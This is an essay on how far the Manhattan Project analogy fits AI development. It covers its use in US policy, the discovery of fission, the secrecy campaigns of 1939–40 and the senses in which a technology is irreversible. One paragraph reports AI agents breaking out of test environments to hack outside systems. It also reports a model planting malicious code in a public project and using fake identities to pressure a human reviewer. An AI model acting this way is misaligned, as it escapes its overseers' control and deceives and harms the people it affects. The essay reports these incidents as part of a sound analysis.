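# Early atomic weapons research and AI development: how far the comparison holds, and whether a technology can be undone

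## What is being compared, and what would "irreversible" mean?

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of power from the atom as "moonshine". Twelve years later, in August 1945, the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs from the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme. People who build, fund, govern and criticise artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the present with that period. According to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other things, but the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed. It usually comes with the claim that nobody can undo a technology once someone has invented it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "undo" means.

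### Who makes the comparison, and for what

American officials mostly use the comparison to call for speed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, asked for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", which gives a project priority for industrial supplies, for the goods that AI development needs. Neither measure addresses the dangers of AGI. All twelve members voted for the report. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the report contained no specific investment strategy. They quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological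 change can often shift the global balance of power.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the label in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, where wartime plants had enriched uranium for the bomb. With OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman beside him, Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He said it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race", according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. The practical announcement that day was a more modest plan for his department to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that Wright posted later in 2025 that the AI race "is the second Manhattan project".

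In November 2025 President Trump used the label in an executive order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The effort he ordered looks little like a bomb programme. The Energy Department is to build a shared computing platform, train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses, in fields from biotechnology to fusion. Universities and companies take part, officials are to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally, and much of the work depends on money Congress has made available. The first year's cohort had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Here "Manhattan Project" conveys urgency and national priority, with little bearing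 on how the work is organised and no implication that it will produce a single weapon.

The official vocabulary can also mislead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" as the government's term, and federal pages now call the whole field "Super Intelligence". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Researchers use superintelligence much more narrowly, to mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The commission's AGI fits neither meaning neatly, since its definition starts with systems "as good as or better than" humans and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

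*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, does mean superintelligence in the narrow sense, and it draws different advice from the nuclear past than the commission did. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They open with Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and with Leo Szilard, the physicist who read about it and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one splitting atom split more than one other. They write that AI "is at a similar stage" and that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". Yet they expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for sole dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.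 Their model is the decades when several countries had the bomb and wanted to keep it from everyone else, whereas the commission's was the years when one country was trying to get it first.

AI researchers often start the comparison from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote about the book in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023). Rhodes discussed the parallel in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, whose host described both cases as work on a "potentially apocalyptic technology within an uncertain arms-race situation". Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, went through the book to ask why many people at the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) keep building them even though they think superintelligence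 might destroy civilisation.

Critics and investors have drawn opposite lessons from the same events. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues nearly the opposite. It reads the film *Oppenheimer* as showing that everything "became inevitable once the technology was built" and that later decisions followed mechanically. The two accounts cannot both be right about the years after 1945, because the scientists' later choices mattered very little if the outcome was already inevitable.

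### Four claims that travel together

People who invoke the atomic bomb in arguments about AI are usually making four claims at once, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One is that experts can miss what is coming. Rutherford is the standard example, and a good one, because he was wrong about his own subject. But a history of the bomb covers a dismissed idea that worked, and doesn't show how many other ideas were rightly dismissed. It is therefore a reason to avoid complacency about AI, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are mistaken. Tallarita describes a stranger failure, in which people see the danger and still do not believe in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy "could destroy the earth if he chose", but he thought this unlikely. Tallarita admits to much the same attitude towards superintelligence, which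 he has worried about since 2015 without changing how he lives.

Another claim is that secrecy fails because other people will repeat a discovery or steal it. James Chadwick, who later headed the British mission to the Manhattan Project, recalled realising in 1941 that "sooner or later these ideas could not be peculiar to us". An AI company has two things to keep secret, the ideas behind a model and the finished model itself, and it might lose one while keeping the other. A leak also doesn't determine who ends up with the technology, since a physicist who knew in 1941 that a bomb was possible was still a very long way from having one.

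Helberg's argument and the government's talk of a race both rest on the claim that rivals make stopping impossible, which is a claim about motives. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, distinguishes two obstacles to collective action, commercial rivalry between AI companies and geopolitical rivalry between the United States and China. Only the second has a close nuclear counterpart, since a handful of states kept tight control of bomb development. Rivalry also depends on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs can change or be wrong. Garton Ash mentions an open letter in which more than a thousand insiders at frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, call for a deliberate slowdown. Signing a letter takes little effort and does not prove that any company would slow down alone, but it does suggest that many of the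 people developing frontier AI would prefer a slower pace.

The last idea is permanence, which means that what people have invented stays invented. It is easy to confuse with inevitability, the idea that the invention was bound to happen. Tallarita finds this second idea in Rhodes and in J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific leader, who said that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". But an inevitable discovery could later fall out of use, and one that better luck or judgement would have prevented could still be permanent.

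### What a technology consists of

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that their knowledge, materials or products can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Uranium can fuel a power station or arm a bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives a similar example for AI, models that help to design drugs but could also help someone make a new pathogen or automate a cyberattack. Giving up a dual-use technology may mean losing its benefits along with its dangers. The loss would probably be greater for AI than it ever would have been for nuclear physics, because AI has spread into finance, healthcare and most other sectors.

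A technology depends partly on explicit knowledge, such as equations, drawings and code, which people can write down and copy. It also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice or by working next to someone who already has it, and can never fully write down. An engineer's sense of why a large training run has started to go wrong is an example. Tacit knowledge can be lost even if the documents survive, because a skill that nobody practises can die out with the last people who had it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this to argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

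AI adds an ingredient with no good nuclear counterpart, the model weights. These are the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers improve. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight; other developers keep theirs on guarded servers. Weights are very expensive to produce, but anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file for almost nothing, whereas a second warhead is also hard to make. Weights are as portable as a weapon's blueprint, but whoever receives them has the finished product rather than instructions for making it.

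Training and running a model also takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Compute is the part of AI that looks most like the nuclear case. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips with uranium and want governments to track them much as they track fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The comparison holds for making new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It is weaker for existing models because, as Makrehchi points out, fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once their weights are available.

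By late 2026, the best such models work as agents that take a goal, plan, write and run code, and carry on for long stretches without help. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They also do things that nobody asked for. Garton Ash reports that within a few months agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their closed test environments and hacked into outside systems on the internet. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model online, the model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a human reviewer into approving it. Experts Garton Ash met in Silicon Valley expect AI to train its own successors within a couple of years.

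### Four senses of irreversibility

A technology is irreversible if going back is impossible or very difficult. The word can refer to knowledge of the technology, the ability to build it, its possession and use, or its consequences.

| Sense | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Physicists published the discovery of fission in 1939, and no one can recall it | Public papers explain how to train large models |
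| Ability to build | A state that scrapped its enrichment plants and lost its weapon designers would need years to make a bomb again | A company that lost its supply of advanced chips could not train a new frontier model |
| Possession and use | South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it | A developer can withdraw a model and delete the weights, if no one else has a copy |
| Consequences | Nothing brings back the people who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | A pathogen that someone designed with a model's help would go on spreading after the model was gone |

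South Africa shows why these senses of "irreversible" need to be kept separate. It gave up its nuclear weapons, but its engineers still knew how to build them, so the saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle held only for the knowledge. The consequences of using a technology can also be permanent even if the technology is abandoned. Closing every laboratory and burning every drawing after a nuclear war would not bring back the dead. Makrehchi's "one-way doors" for AI, such as runaway automation or autonomous agents that act against human intentions, are irreversible in this last sense, because their effects would be just as permanent if the technology were easy to abandon.

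The distinction between ability and possession is less sharp for AI than for bombs. Owning one warhead does not enable a state to make a second, but anyone with a model's weights can make a thousand copies in an afternoon. Publication is therefore permanent, because a company can withdraw a model while the weights are only on its own servers, but not after thousands of strangers have downloaded them, whatever it later learns about the risks. Those strangers still need compute to run the model, and to train a better one they would need far more compute and people with the tacit knowledge.

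These distinctions complicate the a16z line about inevitability, which covers President Truman's order to drop the bomb, the Soviet effort to build one, and Oppenheimer's fear, in the film, of a chain reaction that will destroy the world. Truman's order was a decision about use, which the bomb's existence made possible but not inevitable. The Soviet programme needed materials, plants and people as well as knowledge. The destruction of the world has not happened, "at least not yet", as Tallarita puts it.

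## How did atomic energy go from a dismissed idea to a bomb in twelve years?

Progress was uneven in the twelve years between Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Hiroshima. For the first five, nobody knew of a process that could release useful amounts of atomic energy, the energy stored in the nucleus at the centre of an atom. Two German chemists came upon such a process in December 1938. After a long delay, the United States committed seriously to building a bomb in September 1942, and it dropped one on Hiroshima less than three years later.

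### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Reports differ on what Rutherford said about atomic energy on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. The Times, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more guarded version, in which Rutherford was judging only what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

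The means available to Rutherford were particle accelerators. At his laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons, which are positively charged particles, at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the lowest energy Rutherford mentioned when he reviewed the figures in 1936, the machine used more than 100,000 times as much energy as the reactions released. Rutherford was right about accelerators, but as Europhysics News (2011) pointed out, his remark holds for single reactions and not for a chain reaction.

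Szilard, who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that the answer, which involved the neutron, came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Because it has no electric charge, a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep the reaction going without an accelerator.

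Szilard did not know which element that might be. He suspected beryllium, because the published mass of helium was wrong and the error made beryllium look unstable. He wanted to test all 92 elements in turn, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann could not raise the £2,000 Szilard needed. Szilard later investigated indium, which did not work either. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found the reaction he had been looking for.

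### What fission changed

Physicists had been splitting uranium atoms since 1934 without knowing it. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, the heaviest element then known, and produced several new radioactive substances that gave off electrons. A nucleus that emits an electron gains one unit of positive charge and becomes the next element in the periodic table, so the group appeared to have made elements heavier than uranium. Fermi thought it too early to claim this, but the Italian press claimed it for him. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the uranium might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the world's physicists and chemists missed the true explanation for four years, and Fermi received the 1938 Nobel Prize for elements he had not made.

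The mistake was understandable because, as Badash and colleagues explain, nobody in some forty years of experiments had seen a nucleus throw off anything larger than an alpha particle, a clump of two protons and two neutrons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, therefore assumed that one of the substances from bombarded uranium was radium, which is close to uranium in weight. They tried to isolate it by a standard method, adding barium, which behaves much like radium and carries tiny amounts of it out of solution, and then separating the two by repeated crystallisation. In December 1938 they found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium. As chemists they had to conclude that the substance was barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's, though they called this "a drastic step" that contradicted all experience in nuclear physics.

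Hahn wrote about it to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, worked out what was happening. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch, and its two positively charged ends then repel each other strongly enough to tear it apart. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy, about 200 million electronvolts for each split, compared with a few electronvolts from a chemical reaction. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939 and named the process fission, after the division of living cells.

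Scientists had known since about 1903 that atoms held enormous energy, but they had lacked a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons. In March and April 1939 experimenters in Paris and New York measured between two and three and a half new neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Physicists could then assess whether a bomb was possible by estimating how many neutrons would escape through the surface of the uranium, how many would be lost to impurities, and how much uranium would make up for the losses. Ord counts only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each thought of it independently.

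Some arithmetic explains their excitement. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei (1,000 grams divided by 235, times Avogadro's number, 6.02 × 10²³). If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reaching 2ⁿ after n doublings. Because 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly 81 doublings are enough to reach every nucleus in the kilogram. At ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per doubling, that takes 810 nanoseconds, less than a millionth of a second.

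The last ten doublings release 99.9 per cent of the energy. Halfway through, after 40 doublings, fewer than one nucleus in a trillion has split. If every nucleus split, the kilogram would release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. A real bomb releases far less energy per kilogram because it blows itself apart first. The Hiroshima bomb contained many kilograms of uranium-235 but released the equivalent of only about 13,000 tons.

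### How far the estimates missed

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process will separate them. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could expect to separate enough uranium-235, and that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

The next month Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published the first estimate of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. His figure was 44 tons. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "something like a pound or two" for uranium-235. Most of the difference is due to Perrin having considered a different material. Writers often compare the two figures, which wrongly suggests that physicists had been off by a factor of tens of thousands. Ord describes Perrin's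 figure as an estimate for uranium-235, but Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, explains that it was for uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes (forms of the same element that differ in weight). Reed gives the result as about 40 metric tons, which is the same amount as 44 American tons.

Frisch and Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked the question that mattered for a weapon: what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235? *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) reports that they put the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms. They had overestimated how readily a neutron splits a nucleus, but Reed calls their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March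 1940* (1940) warned the British government of a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

The government responded by setting up a group of scientists, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the group estimated the critical mass at ten kilograms and expected that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Ord compares the group's other predictions with what happened.

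| Estimate | Predicted | Actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass of uranium-235 (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) | About 0.6 kg | About 46 kg | Reed |
| Explosive power of a uranium bomb (MAUD, 1941) | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons | Ord |
| Cost of plant for uranium-235 (MAUD, 1941) | $20 million | At least $870 million | Ord |
| Running cost per uranium bomb (MAUD, 1941) | $1.4 million | About $97 million | Ord |

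By 1941 the physical estimates were within a factor of about five, which was good enough to plan with. But the plant cost more than 40 times what MAUD had expected, and running it cost about 70 times as much per bomb. Running costs were higher partly because the Americans put five or six times as much uranium-235 into the Hiroshima bomb as MAUD had allowed for, but MAUD's estimate per kilogram was also too low by a factor of more than ten. Ord points out that the cost of a bomb depends on the amount of uranium-235 multiplied by the work of separating each kilogram. Both numbers were uncertain, and underestimating both makes the product much too low.

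The errors also affected what governments did, since Bohr's pessimism was a reason not to start and the low figures from Birmingham and MAUD were a reason to go ahead. Badash and colleagues remark that nobody in 1939 could have predicted the final bill of two billion dollars, "or history might have been different".

### What the bomb took

According to Ord, the American programme spent $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. It spent more than 99 per cent of this in the last three years, after General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and the project received top priority for supplies. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and the whole programme cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost one in a thousand of the population.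 Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million people worked on the project at some point.

Bohr had said that building the bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory", and when he saw the plants he joked that he had been right. The plants were huge, but the bomb project's total cost equaled nine days of American war spending, or a third of what the country spent on tanks.

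Most of the money went on producing material for the bombs. Oak Ridge, where most of the plants separated uranium-235, took 60 per cent. Hanford, in Washington State, took another 20 per cent for reactors that turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which also sustains a chain reaction and is far easier to separate. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. Ord warns against concluding that the science was the easy part. The project employed perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, and no country could have found many more at any price during the war.

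Groves's project pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time, and both succeeded within weeks of each other. In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago had started and stopped the first controlled chain reaction. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. On 6 August American airmen dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, which killed about 70,000 people immediately and about 140,000 within five months. On 9 August they dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

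### Is expert dismissal weak evidence?

Rutherford, the standard example of an expert who failed to foresee the use of atomic energy, may have foreseen it. In a 2011 paper quoted by Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argued that Rutherford expected a devastating weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy "to disguise and postpone" it. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

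Other evidence counts against Jenkin. Rutherford was just as dismissive in private, where he had no reason to mislead the public, and told an old friend that he slept "quite soundly" at night. In 1936 he told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for obtaining energy, which he would have been unlikely to say if he was trying to hide them. He probably believed what he said about accelerators and kept an open mind about neutrons. Bohr is a better example of an expert who was wrong. In January 1936 he said that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, but Hahn and Strassmann split uranium less than three years later.

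The usual story leaves out the ideas that experts were right to dismiss. Badash and colleagues collected predictions from the four decades before fission, many now forgotten. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycles. A few years later the press said an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In January 1933 a new accelerator prompted the newspaper headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane correctly predicted that people would eventually release the energy of the atom, but he expected them to reach the moon first. For thirty years sceptics correctly replied that radium was too scarce and accelerators too wasteful.

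Both the sceptics and the enthusiasts reasoned from processes they already knew. The enthusiasts expected someone to make those processes more efficient, but nobody expected a new one. The experts' judgement was therefore a good guide to particular methods but not to the future of the whole field. It could also change quickly. When the physicist Luis Alvarez told Oppenheimer about fission in January 1939, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals on Alvarez's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about bombs.

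This supports only a limited conclusion about AI, that an expert may well be right that a particular method will never produce superintelligence and still have little idea whether another will. Finding out whether AI's sceptics have a worse record than its enthusiasts would require scoring dated forecasts from both. The comparison with 1933 is also strained for existing AI, because companies are already selling systems that do skilled work. The closer parallel is with 1939 to 1941, when physicists knew about the reaction and made their largest errors over quantities and costs. Superintelligence may need a further discovery on the scale of fission or only more investment in known methods, and we cannot tell which from nuclear history.

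People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction, and the physicist Isidor Rabi told him that Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi why, he said that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", which he put at ten per cent when Rabi pressed him. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

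Fermi meant "conservative" as a scientist does who will not announce a result without evidence, and Szilard meant it as an engineer does who builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Neither meaning is a mistake about probability. If a precaution reliably prevents a disaster that has a ten per cent chance of happening, it is worth taking whenever the disaster would be more than ten times as harmful as the precaution. By that standard, Szilard had the better argument about a bomb in Hitler's hands, provided that secrecy would have worked. His rule is harder to apply when the precaution is burdensome or may fail, and applying it to every frightening idea would have meant keeping beryllium research secret in the 1930s, though beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction. The rule still implies that an AI expert who thinks catastrophe unlikely needs a further reason for doing nothing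 about it.

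## Could the discovery have been kept secret?

Nobody could have hidden fission itself, because Hahn published it almost at once. In early 1939 physicists could still hide whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and later they could hide which materials would work in a bomb. The neutron count was published by the end of April 1939, but some of the results on materials stayed out of the journals until after the war.

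### The patent

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The Army was not interested, according to Szilard's biographer in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview*. Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, then helped him place the patent with the Admiralty, and it became a military secret around 1936.

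Szilard also wanted physicists to agree to share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted in 1935 that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Weart's 1976 history *Scientists with a secret* describes how coolly the leading British physicists received him. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and secrecy in science was alien to them.

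The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard expected a secret military patent to be seen by officials who might pay for the research. Wellerstein doubts that the patent was an attempt to keep the idea from Germany. It achieved neither aim, because the officials paid for nothing and other physicists thought of the chain reaction themselves as soon as they heard about fission.

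### New York and Paris, spring 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, said that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Joliot-Curie's group had good reason to think that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March *Nature* published the group's finding that fission releases neutrons.

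By then Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he agreed to follow the majority because "after all this is a democracy", and he asked the journal to wait.

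When the French paper reached New York, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each fission released. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends tried to get other laboratories to agree. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and so did a group in Washington that was working on the same problem. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a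 letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. The French had not yet agreed to the plan.

Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart found several reasons in the participants' papers and recollections:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- He did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting.
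- If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he thought much closer than a bomb.
- He thought the news was already out, because an American press release had reported neutrons from the Washington group.

Joliot-Curie was mistaken about the Washington press release. The neutrons it described came seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, and Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now". Pegram then gave up on secrecy, and Columbia published too.

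On 22 April Nature printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, and the War Office began a secret project straight afterwards.

Katja Grace's 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, examined Szilard's campaign. According to MIRI's summary, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, the French publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The publication certainly prompted the letters in Germany, but the programmes would probably have started soon even without it, since fission was public and other physicists could measure the neutrons it released. Silence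 from Paris might still have delayed them by some months because, as Weart points out, the experiment was difficult and only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing it.

### Why one refusal was enough

Philosophers call the problem that defeated Szilard the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the member most eager to take it decides for everyone.

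Suppose that ten laboratories know a result that nobody should publish, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. That chance would fall to 10 per cent only if each laboratory's chance of publishing were about 1 per cent.

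If the same ten laboratories vote, and publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of publishing by mistake falls to about one in 7,000. Fermi had accepted such a rule, but it bound only the physicists in New York. But a majority can also suppress a result that the world needs, and voting offers much less protection if the laboratories share a prejudice and so tend to make the same mistake.

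The laboratories of 1939 did not decide independently either. The French published partly because they expected someone else to. A laboratory that would otherwise have kept quiet may publish if it believes silence will only give a rival the credit, so competition can make secrecy less likely than the simple calculation suggests.

### Graphite, plutonium and the journals

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to impose secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications their careers depended on. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

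In February, Szilard had already asked the Physical Review not to print his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep their measurement secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

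Keeping Fermi's graphite measurement secret may have been the campaign's greatest success. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in the Physical Review in 1940, and Germany seems to have missed it. German physicists might have missed Fermi's too, though they had more reason to look out for his name. British physicists also misjudged graphite until the Americans corrected them.

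In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make plutonium, which did not yet have a name. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. The delay gained very little time against Germany, because German physicists had the same idea in July. The Soviet Union learned of the idea only in 1943, from spies.

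The system still depended on each author seeing the danger. On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then found a better way to keep fission research secret. He chaired a small uranium committee at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked the editors of scientific journals to send him every paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would pass sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. France was collapsing, and the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence,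 who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. After Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that winter, the details stayed unpublished until after the war, as Inference (2021) recounts.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory. An author who saw no danger in a paper could no longer decide alone to publish it. But by Ord's account, Soviet physicists noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent Americans were disappearing from the journals, and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb.

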